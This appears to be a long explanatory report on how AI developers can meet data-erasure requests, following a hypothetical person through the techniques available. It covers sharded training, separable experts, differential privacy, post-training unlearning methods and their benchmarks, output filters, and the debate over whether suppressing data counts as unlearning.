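The large developers' procedures mostly affect outputs and future training. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* reports that people can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove personal data. Given what the company told Schrems, OpenAI probably blocks answers when a request succeeds. Meta, Anthropic and most of their large competitors let their users opt out of training.

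These opt-outs help people with an account, but not a forum member whose post a crawler has collected. They also do not change already-trained models.

In 2025, 32 European authorities reviewed how organisations in general handle erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations and 764 answered. More than half of those were public bodies, so the results are weak evidence about AI companies. About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Those that carried out enforcement actions found that refusals were mostly justified. Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years.

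Several of the errors would matter for AI too. The EDPB describes organisations that closed a customer's account and treated this as erasure while keeping the data. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake with Marta Lind's account. Many organisations excluded back-ups from erasure by default without giving a reason, and a developer's old corpus snapshots are much like back-ups. Some anonymised data badly instead of deleting it. Replacing Lind's name in the forum post would not be enough if the post still named her town and clinic. Seventeen authorities reported organisations with no procedure for such requests, or an incomplete one.

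### Marta Lind writes three letters

For the court report, she sends the developer the 40 web addresses and objects because the old case still harms her job searches. The developer should delete the copies from its dataset and leave them out in future. It should also search for her name, since there may be copies at addresses she does not know. If its tests show that the model connects her with a court, she is in a good position under CNIL's approach, because she is a private person and the subject is damaging. Even then, she will probably get a filter rather than a retrained model. The report also stays online. She can ask the newspaper to remove it, but the newspaper can rely on freedom of expression, so asking search engines to delist the pages may work better.

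Marta Lind's letter about the forum post can be shorter. If no exception in Article 9 covers the post, its use was unlawful and she doesn't have to explain her situation. The developer must delete the post from the dataset and keep its address on a list, or it won't recognise the post in another Common Crawl snapshot. The model very probably retained nothing from the post, in which case the developer can describe its tests and leave the weights unchanged. It should be careful about adding a filter for her as a precaution. CNIL prefers general rules that prevent a chatbot from revealing personal data over a blacklist of people who have made requests, because gaps in the chatbot's answers can identify those people. If a chatbot discussed anyone's health except hers, a stranger could infer that there was something to find.

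Her chats are the easiest to locate, since they are in her account. She can delete them and switch off training, or withdraw her consent if the provider relied on it. She can also ask the provider to test whether the models it has already trained complete her address when given text from the letters the assistant helped her write. Her brother, whose divorce she discussed, has the same rights over what she typed about him. But the provider has no account for him and knows him only as "my brother", so it can answer that it cannot identify him. He would have to show which chat mentions him, which he can learn only from her.

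## Building models so that data can be removed

Marta Lind will probably get a filter instead of a retrained model because most developers train one model on the whole corpus at once, so her texts may have affected any of its weights. A developer that expects deletion requests can instead confine each text's influence to one part of the model, which it can later retrain or switch off, or limit how much any single text can change the model during training.

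### What counts as removal

The strictest definition of successful removal comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. Let D be the corpus, F the data to forget, A the training procedure and U the removal procedure. U achieves exact unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

In words, training on Marta Lind's post and then removing it must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the post. The definition compares probabilities because training starts from random weights and uses the texts in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different weights. A developer therefore can't prove removal by showing that the new weights differ from the old ones.

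The standard applies to the procedure, so nobody can confirm that it has been met by questioning one finished model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the standard requires equal distributions, and that agreement on a limited list of prompts is not enough. The standard also does not require the model to be ignorant of the fact. If the developer removes 39 copies of the court report and misses one, it has properly unlearned the 39, but the model may still connect Marta Lind with the court.

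Retraining from scratch without the data necessarily meets the standard, but it is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If one repeat of that training run covered 10,000 erasure requests, it would cost $49,000 per request.

Repeating a training run is still much cheaper than developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. A developer that retrains already knows which settings work, so it can skip the experiments. But it would have to retrain for every new batch of requests, using chips it wants for its next model.

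### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to meet the same standard, called SISA after its four steps (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated):

1. The developer splits the corpus at random into S parts of equal size, called shards, and puts each text in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
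4. When a user asks something, all S models answer, and the software combines the answers by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities.

To delete a text, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the last copy of that shard's model saved before training on the text's slice, and continues training from there without the text. The other models were not trained on the text, so they stay as they are.

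The saving depends on how many requests arrive together. A random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. On average, K requests therefore touch

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

shards. With 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
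| 40 | 17.4 | 87% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99.4% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found in their experiments that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard, or fewer than 60 in total with 20 shards. Dividing each shard into 50 slices would reduce the average computation for a single request from 5% to about 3.4% of a full retraining, but the developer would have to store 1,000 copies of the weights.

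With more shards, a developer could handle more deletion requests, but each model would have less data to learn from. Bourtoule and colleagues cite work based on Google's experience with delisting that suggests people ask to delete about one item in a million. At that rate, the 5 billion documents of FineWeb-2 would lead to 5,000 requests. To stay below three requests per shard, the developer would need almost 1,700 shards. Each would hold about 1.8 billion tokens, whereas the Apertus team trained its model on 15 trillion.

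Quality already falls with 20 shards. On two simple tasks, SISA handled small batches of requests faster than full retraining, 4.63 times as fast for classifying shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for recognising house numbers in photographs, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's first five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Most of this loss disappeared when every shard's model started from a base model already trained on public data. But the guarantee then no longer covers the data in the base model, and for web text that public data is what people want removed.

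Sharding has further drawbacks for language models. All 20 models would have to process every question, so each answer would need roughly 20 times the computing power of a single model of the same size. Lizzo and Heck consider the method rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training pipelines and far more storage, and they cite research in which it made language models less fair. Sharding also doesn't help a developer that has already trained its model in one piece.

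According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds only if deletion requests do not depend on what the model has revealed, but real requests often do. For example, people may ask for deletion after a chatbot names them. Whom it names depends partly on how the developer happened to split the corpus, so the list of people who remain still depends slightly on the original model, including its deleted data. The paper's remedy is to draw each shard independently of the others, so that one text may land in several shards or in none.

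### Models with parts that a developer can switch off

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a design closer to how developers build large models today. FlexOlmo, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is a mixture of experts, a model with several sub-networks called experts and a router that selects which ones to use for each token. The Ai2 team trained each expert on a different dataset, whereas the experts in an ordinary model of this kind train together on all the data.

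Researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text. For each of seven other datasets, including news, Reddit posts and mathematics, they copied part of the public model and trained the copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of that dataset, while keeping the public model's weights fixed. They then combined the public model and the seven experts into one model. To remove the news data, a developer deletes the news expert and its entry in the router, without any further training.

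Shi and colleagues report much smaller losses of quality than sharding caused on a hard task. On 31 tests, the complete model scored 52.4 on average, against 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller, four-part version of FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other results.

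Someone who shares an expert might worry that others could recover the data behind it, so the team also tried to extract the mathematical documents from the model. It gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and counted a document as extracted if one of ten attempts was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for a model that had never seen the documents, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the documents. Removing the expert should therefore bring the rate back to about 0.1%, which a model can reach by predicting formulaic text.

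An optional step slightly weakens the guarantee. After joining the parts, the developer can improve the router by adjusting it on public texts that resemble each private dataset. Software trained on the private datasets selects these texts, so the router may retain a trace of a dataset even after the developer deletes its expert. Leaving out this step avoids the problem but lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

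The main limitation is that the developer can only switch off a whole dataset. To delete one person's text, it has to retrain the expert trained on it, which takes 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed. The design does not help if the text is in the public model's data. Every expert started as a copy of the public model and trained alongside it, so changing the public model means retraining all of them. Despite its name, the public data, which comes from Common Crawl, is full of text about private people.

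### Certified removal

Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical, and a weaker standard accepts that they are close. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, give the usual definition. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + ζ

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The number ε limits how far the probabilities may differ as a ratio, and ζ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

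The best-known method, published by Chuan Guo and colleagues in 2020, works on simple models. It calculates how strongly the deleted data influenced the weights and how sharply the training error curves around their current values, then estimates in one step what the weights would have been without that data. Because the estimate is slightly off, the method also adds random noise to hide any remaining trace of the data.

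Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* that such methods are hard to scale up because many of them need either the full dataset or a stored table of the error's curvature, with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, that table would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, the method by Guo and colleagues can handle complex models only by using features learned by another model. That other model must be trained either on public data, which the method's guarantee doesn't cover, or with differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues describe a different approach for large networks, in which the developer trains the finished model further on the remaining data while adding noise.

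### Differential privacy

A developer can also give everyone in the corpus such a guarantee before anybody asks. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the one for certified removal, but it compares two training runs whose data differ by one unit, and no removal takes place. The developer chooses the unit, which may be a sentence, a document or everything from one person, and the guarantee covers nothing larger.

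To achieve this, the developer changes the training steps so that the software calculates separately how each unit would change the weights, shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, adds the changes together, and adds random noise. The limit keeps any one text from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn, so each step has to combine many texts.

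Google trained VaultGemma this way and released it in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion weights and was trained on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps, each combining about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one sequence, or about 770 words.

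With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without a certain sequence about Marta Lind answers "a court case" in 2% of its replies about her. A model trained with the sequence can then give that answer in at most about 15% of its replies about her. The real difference is probably much smaller.

### A guarantee for sequences, applied to a person

A person can appear in more than one sequence, and the guarantee weakens quickly when she does. If she appears in k sequences, the limit for all of them together is about k × ε. Take an answer that a model trained without her data would give once in a million replies:

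| Sequences about her | ε for all of them | Highest chance of the answer under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20 | No limit |

For ten sequences, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the model could give the answer every time without violating the guarantee. The allowance δ also grows, to almost 1%.

Google's data mixture included some documents up to seven times, though most sources supplied each document fewer than three times. The technical report treats repeated sequences as separate units, so a text that someone wrote once can count several times. For a text included seven times, ε would be 14, and the guarantee would again set no limit on the one-in-a-million answer.

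The mathematics only limits what the model can do, so researchers have also tested what it does in practice. Google's team ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples and found no memorisation, whereas every other Gemma model showed some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that random samples mostly miss the texts that models memorise. They tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, against 10.9% for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and 10.7% for the 1-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. The researchers could not see Google's training data, so they cannot be sure how often it contained each passage. Still,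 the result is what one would expect from VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which is strong for text that occurs once and weak for text that occurs often.

Diwan and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma with 200 openings such as "Email address of Mark is". In two cases it produced details that they could trace to a real person. Two cases are too few to show memorisation, and the details came from public pages that may have many copies.

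The privacy guarantee lowers the model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, answered 39.8%. According to its technical report, VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The loss is largest on facts, which makes sense because the method suppresses whatever only a few texts mention.

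Differentially private training also has a drawback for data protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of true statements in answers from VaultGemma, which was trained this way, and Gemma 3, which was not. The share averaged 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 on AI topics, and 39.5% and 50.4% on science topics. Other differences between the two models may explain some of the gap. But a model trained this way may leak less about private people while inventing more false claims about them, like those ChatGPT made about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

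Some developers may pre-train a model normally and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. A chatbot provider could protect its users' chats this way. According to the technical report, this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal data from the web during pre-training.

### Whether a privately trained model needs erasure

If a text hardly changed the model, a developer might argue that there is nothing to erase from the weights. The argument is good for someone who appears in only one sequence, because retraining without her text would give a model that behaves almost the same towards her. The developer can prove this, while other developers can only run tests. The argument also fits one part of the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity, which compares a model trained with a person's data to one trained without it.

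Bourtoule and colleagues reject the argument because differential privacy makes a text's influence small but never zero, and a model with ε = 0 could not learn anything. They are right that this falls short of exact unlearning, but the law does not clearly demand that much, since the Board's test disregards insignificant likelihoods. Whether ε = 2 is small enough is a harder question. Someone who thought it equally likely that Marta Lind's post was or wasn't in the corpus could, in the worst case, become 88% sure after studying the model. A developer that relied on the guarantee alone would have to explain why that change is insignificant.

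The choice of unit is a more serious weakness of differential privacy. The guarantee is strongest for people whose data occurs once, but ordinary models seldom memorise such data anyway, so for these people differential privacy mainly proves what was already likely. The guarantee is weakest for people whose data occurs many times. They have the most reason to ask for erasure, and differential privacy does not remove the need for it.

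A guarantee for each person would solve this. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), recommends one where the data clearly belongs to particular users. Marta Lind's chats fit this description because the provider can treat everything in her account as one unit. The guarantee would cover her brother's divorce only in what she herself wrote about it. Developers can't form such units from web data because nobody knows which pages concern the same person.

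Differential privacy also leaves the stored corpus unchanged. Xu and colleagues note that it limits the influence of the training data but does not carry out later removal requests. The developer would still have to delete Marta Lind's texts from its dataset and leave them out of its next model.

### Designs for the court report and the forum post

Differential privacy would suit the forum post best. If the post is in one sequence, a model like VaultGemma would give almost the same answers about Marta Lind's illness as a model that never saw it, and she would not have to ask for anything. This also protects people who never learn that a developer has their data. But the developer must first remove copies from repeated crawls and from replies that quote her, and avoid sampling the same document several times, because ε grows with each copy and would reach 40 with 20 copies.

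With sharding, a person who wants her data removed would have to request it, and the developer would retrain one shard out of 20. The developer can afford this if it collects requests and retrains on a schedule, but the model would be weaker for every user.

Differential privacy does little for the court report, because its 40 copies bring ε to 80 unless the developer removes most of them. Random sharding saves little computation, because the 40 copies would touch about 17 of the 20 shards, and her request alone would take 87% of the computation of a full retraining. The developer would do better to keep similar documents together. If all 40 copies were in one shard, the request would take 5%. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar, grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted, though they warn that grouping people this way can make a model less fair.

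A separate news expert, as in FlexOlmo, has the same advantage. The developer could retrain the expert every few months without the reports that people have asked to have deleted, and switch it off in the meantime if a case is urgent. But software has to sort the documents. The Ai2 team used a classifier to pick out news articles, and it might miss a copy of a report on a discussion site. That copy would end up in the public model, where it is most expensive to remove.

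The two designs can be combined, since each data owner in FlexOlmo can decide whether to train its expert with differential privacy. A developer could train the public part with differential privacy, so that stray copies there have little effect, and keep news and forums in experts that it can retrain. The public part would be much weaker, and nobody appears to have built such a model at commercial scale. If the developer published the weights, people who had already downloaded the old news expert could keep using it.

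## Unlearning after training, and output filters

Sharding, separate experts and differential privacy help only developers that planned for deletion before training. Most developers already have a finished model, trained in one piece, when a request like Marta Lind's arrives. They can still use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights so that the model behaves more like one that never saw her data. Or they can leave what the model has retained in place and filter its answers.

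### Changing the weights

Most methods train the finished model a little further with a new objective. Xu and colleagues give its general form, which the software tries to make as small as possible:

J = a × L_forget + b × L_keep + c × Ω

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the texts to forget. L_keep stays low as long as the model handles a sample of other texts well. Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values. By setting the numbers a, b and c, the developer decides how much damage to accept in exchange for more forgetting.

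The simplest version of L_forget is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse:

L_forget = average of log P(x; Θ) over the texts x to forget

Here Θ is the set of weights and P(x; Θ) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. Ordinary training raises log P, and gradient ascent lowers it. Suppose the model has learned the court report and gives "court" a probability of 60% after "Marta Lind appeared in", so the logarithm is −0.51. If a model that never saw the report would give 2%, gradient ascent should stop at −3.91. But the formula contains no stopping point, and the logarithm can keep falling, to −13.8 at a probability of one in a million and further still. Gradient ascent also lowers the probabilities of "appeared" and "in", which the model needs for other text.

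L_keep is meant to limit this damage. It's usually the ordinary training loss on texts the model should still handle well, though some developers instead train the model to match its own earlier predictions on those texts. Even with this term, gradient ascent can ruin a model, and Lizzo and Heck call it notoriously unstable at scale.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), published in 2024, adds a brake. It borrows from the stage of training in which developers adjust a model using ratings of its answers, and treats the text to forget as a badly rated answer:

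L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P(x; Θ) / P(x; Θ₀))^β)

Θ₀ is the original weights, and β is a number the developer chooses. The loss can no longer fall below zero, and the push weakens as the model moves away from the original. With β = 1, the push is as strong as gradient ascent at the beginning, 18% as strong once the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 2% as strong at a hundredth. With β close to zero, the push barely weakens and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The weakening has a drawback, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

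Other methods work on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. One from 2024, designed to remove dangerous knowledge, uses these two terms:

L_forget = average of ‖h(x; Θ) − s × u‖² over the texts to forget

L_keep = average of ‖h(x; Θ) − h(x; Θ₀)‖² over the texts to keep

h(x; Θ) is the representation of x at one chosen layer, u is a random direction, s sets how far to go in that direction, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The forget term drags the representation of the unwanted topic to a meaningless place, so the later layers have nothing to work with. The keep term holds everything else where it was. The result is a model that gets confused when the topic comes up, whereas a model that had never met the topic would answer fluently and get it wrong.

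Another method takes less computation and uses arithmetic on the weights. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the texts to forget, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's. The difference is the change caused by learning those texts, and the developer subtracts it from the original weights.

### Controlling the answers

Refusal training teaches a model to reply "I don't know" when someone asks about Marta Lind. It also adjusts the weights, but the aim is to change the reply, and what the model learned about her may well survive. Without any training, the provider can add a hidden instruction to each conversation that tells the model not to discuss her. *ICCU* (2026) describes a version for a steady flow of erasure requests, in which the provider collects the requests and periodically adds new refusal rules.

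*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) takes a more elaborate approach, training a small assistant model to learn the texts to be forgotten and as little as possible about anything else. Each time the main model chooses its next token, the software subtracts a multiple of the assistant's score for each candidate from the main model's score. If only someone who had read the court report would expect "court" at that point, the subtraction lowers the score for "court" and the main model chooses another token.

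An output filter can be a list of names or an AI model that classifies text.

These tools need access to the information they hide. The assistant model has to memorise the report, and a filter has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves to a separate tool, so that it could find those images on its platform and remove them. To be removed from a company's model, Marta Lind would likewise have to let the company keep her name, and perhaps the subject she wants hidden.

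### What TOFU and MUSE tested

Early benchmarks still shape how researchers judge unlearning methods. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tested how well the methods could remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compared the results with a copy fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model could not have learned about them from any other text.

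To measure forgetting, they compared how probable the model found wrong answers and the right one:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer)

The test adjusts each probability for the answer's length. It also rewords the right answer, so that a model can't pass merely by losing the original wording. A model that has learned about the author gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which makes R low. A model never trained on the author has no such preference, so unlearning should produce the same spread of R as in the comparison model. A model with a very high R also fails, because it avoids the right answer more than a model that had never learned it would.

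Maini and colleagues also tested whether the model retained information about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. None of their four methods unlearned effectively, and removing some authors damaged the model's information about others. Later methods did better on the easiest task, removing two authors, where the assistant-model approach scored 0.99 out of 1.0 for forgetting. With 10 or 20 authors, its answers stayed closest to the comparison model's, while the other methods mostly produced nonsense.

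TOFU imitates a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. That is closer to Marta Lind's forum post than to her court report, but the resemblance is loose because TOFU's models learned about its fictitious authors in a short extra round of training at the end. Benchmarks about real people avoid this artificiality, but according to *Confess What You Know* (2026), it is difficult to isolate what a model has memorised about a real person from unstructured text.

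MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, followed TOFU with six criteria:

- (a) The model no longer reproduces the text word for word.
- (b) It can no longer answer questions about the content.
- (c) Membership inference, the statistical test of whether a text was in the training data, gives the same result as for a retrained model.
- (d) The model still works well on other material.
- (e) The method copes with large amounts of text.
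- (f) The method copes with one request after another.

For (c), the benchmark compares the model with one retrained without the text. But for (a) and (b), it treats a lower score as better, so a model that refuses every question about the text gets the best possible score.

### One request after another

People request deletion at different times, and the damage to the model from each removal adds up. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared models that had unlearned several sets of data in sequence with models that had unlearned each set separately. At the same level of forgetting, the models that unlearned in sequence lost more general ability, and the extra loss grew with each step.

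Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, attribute part of this to words that the requests share. Two people's letters may share only ordinary language, but each removal makes the model slightly less likely to produce that language, and after enough removals it can barely use it. When they applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, the model broke down after only 25 requests.

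Their own method, FIT, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher technique depending on how strongly the model reacts to the text, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for it. They tested it on up to 300 requests in a row, where earlier studies had typically stopped below ten. The test material consisted of 600 short texts by GPT-4o, a third of them containing personal information. The first two columns of scores show how closely each model matched one that had never seen the deleted texts, with 1 for a perfect match:

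| Llama 3 after 300 requests | Match on deleted texts | Match on kept texts | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with a keep term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

MMLU offers four possible answers to each question, so the model that went through gradient ascent did no better than chance. FIT kept nearly all of the model's general ability, but its match with the comparison model on the deleted texts fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. On Qwen3, a model with 14 billion weights, the match was closer, at 0.89, but the model lost more than ten points on mathematics (74.3% against 84.8%).

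Preserving a model's abilities can weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, on four successive deletion requests drawn from MUSE's news articles. The model lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. With an extra term that separates the representations of deleted and kept texts, it lost 3.0%. But over successive requests, forgetting weakened with the extra term and strengthened without it, so the two versions ended with similar overall scores.

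*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) takes a geometric approach to the same problem, removing from each update the part that would interfere with earlier deletions. With this step, models kept more ability than without it and forgot just as well. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports results close to those of retraining over five rounds of 80 TOFU questions each.

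These numbers come mostly from teams that tested their own methods. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that results depend strongly on how researchers tune each method, and that the rule for choosing the final version can change how the methods rank. The FIT tests were also small. They covered 300 requests, while a corpus the size of FineWeb-2 might bring 5,000, and they used models much smaller than commercial ones.

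### How "forgotten" data returns

A model can answer every question about a person wrongly and still contain the correct answers. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They trained two models until they had memorised all these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of them. They then examined the probabilities inside the altered models rather than the models' replies.

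After gradient ascent with a keep term, a model produced gibberish when asked for the postcodes, but Hu and colleagues could still recover about 97% of them from its probabilities, by a measure that counts matching characters. Refusal training hid the data even less well. On a scale from 0 for perfect recall to 1 for none, the model's error on years of birth was 0.82 when it answered normally and 0.03 when Hu and colleagues looked behind the refusals. When they examined a model that had never seen the details in the same way, they found only guesses.

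The postcode test covered only five people, so the exact percentage means little. The contrast with the comparison model is more convincing because it appeared for all four kinds of detail under the gradient-ascent methods. NPO was more resistant but left traces that a wider search could find. Hu and colleagues also found that settings that made a model harder to examine in this way often made it much less useful.

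Compressing a model can bring back unlearned data even when nobody is trying to recover it. Providers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding both values to 0.5 undoes the change. Earlier research found that compression partly restored knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. Compression alone restored little of the invented people's details, so the risk seems to depend on the kind of data and on how far the weights have moved.

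Slight further training can have the same effect, even on unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of forgetting shallow. They argue that a good test should measure how readily the model relearns the material after small changes to its weights, because its behaviour when tested shows too little. In their experiments on image classifiers, models treated with most unlearning methods relearned the deleted material differently from a model retrained without it. Developers keep training their models after release, and customers adapt them to their own purposes. An update about cooking could therefore restore Marta Lind's court case months after a company had removed it.

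Deleting data from a model can also draw attention to that data. Someone who has the model from before and after the deletion can look for questions the two versions answer differently. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise studies that used such comparisons to work out which data a developer had removed. They note that companies normally replace the old model at once, so outsiders rarely have both. This is true of chatbots, but older versions of open-weight models stay on people's computers. Zheng and colleagues also showed that the altered model alone can be enough. They tested image classifiers that had unlearned a whole category of pictures, which is far easier to detect than the removal of one person from a language model. Developers can make the comparison less revealing by handling many deletion requests in one update.

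### A text is easier to remove than a person

The formal standard for unlearning starts from a list of texts, but Marta Lind wants the model to stop producing text about her, so someone has to decide which texts belong on the list. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a developer to delete images of her. The developer has to decide whether that includes family photos and pictures in which she stands in the background. In Marta Lind's case, the 40 copies of the court report clearly belong on the list. Readers' comments under the article probably do, and her brother's post about driving her to a dialysis clinic might.

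*ICCU* makes a similar point about TOFU, where forgetting an invented author means forgetting the author's birthplace, parents and books as well as the name. A model that no longer completes "Marta Lind appeared in" may still name her when someone asks who was on trial in her town in 2012.

Even a perfect list doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's illness from other clues. Such an inference doesn't mean the unlearning failed, because a model never trained on that person's data could make it too. A user can also paste the court report into the chat, or the assistant can find it on the web, and the model will then discuss the case as if no unlearning had taken place.

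Unlearning can also affect other people with the same name. Suppose another Marta Lind is a lawyer who appears in court every week. Lowering the probability of "court" after "Marta Lind" makes the model worse at describing the lawyer, who did not ask for erasure and may depend on people finding her. The developer could add texts about the lawyer to the sample it wants the model to keep, if it knows that she exists. For a common name, it would need texts about every namesake.

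### Where filters block too much

A filter on the name has the same problem in a cruder form. If it blocks every answer that contains "Marta Lind", users can get no answer that names the lawyer. If it blocks only answers that combine the name with "court", it still blocks descriptions of the lawyer's work. Either version lets through an answer about "the woman from the 2012 trial", which is enough for a neighbour to know who is meant.

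A general filter that recognises private information, the kind CNIL prefers, does not need a list of names. But when few answers reveal private information, most of those it blocks can be harmless. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, of which 1,000 reveal something private about a stranger. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would block 950 harmful answers and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked answers would be mistakes.

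Some of those mistakes would hurt the people the filter is meant to protect. When Marta Lind asks the assistant to write to her landlord, she wants her address in the letter, and a patient who asks about her own diagnosis wants an answer. The filter can also mistake biographies, family histories and news summaries for private information, because it has no information about why someone is asking. Bogen and colleagues describe the same effect in copyright, where a filter broad enough to block every picture of Spiderman would also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. The developer can loosen the filter, but then more private information gets through.

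### Whether suppression is enough

Researchers use "unlearning" for nearly everything described so far, including refusals and filters, though some object to this broad use. Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output. They argue that a filter leaves the data in the weights, and that removal does not guarantee the information will stay out of the output, since a model can generate a phone number even after the developer has deleted every text that contained it.

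Sangyeon Yoon, Yeachan Jun and Albert No argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (June 2026) that the term should be used only for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would use other names for refusals, filters and the removal of "harmful knowledge", and also for gradient ascent and NPO when nobody has compared the result with a retrained model.

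They worry most that loose language distorts the research. If a benchmark counts a failure to answer as forgetting, the methods that make a model refuse most reliably score best. A model retrained without the deleted texts may still answer some of the questions correctly, because it can guess or because the fact appears elsewhere, so a score of zero may even show that the unlearning method has gone wrong. They also point to effects that no question about the deleted texts would reveal. For example, a model trained without permission on another company's mathematical reasoning may stop reciting the solutions after unlearning but keep the skill.

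The opposing view, which many benchmarks take for granted, is that people who worry about privacy worry about exposure, so there is no harm if nobody can get the information out of the product. Retraining can protect them less well than a filter if the developer misses a copy or the model starts to invent what it no longer knows. A filter that works would help Marta Lind, who wants employers to stop reading about an old court case, more than the removal of 39 copies out of 40.

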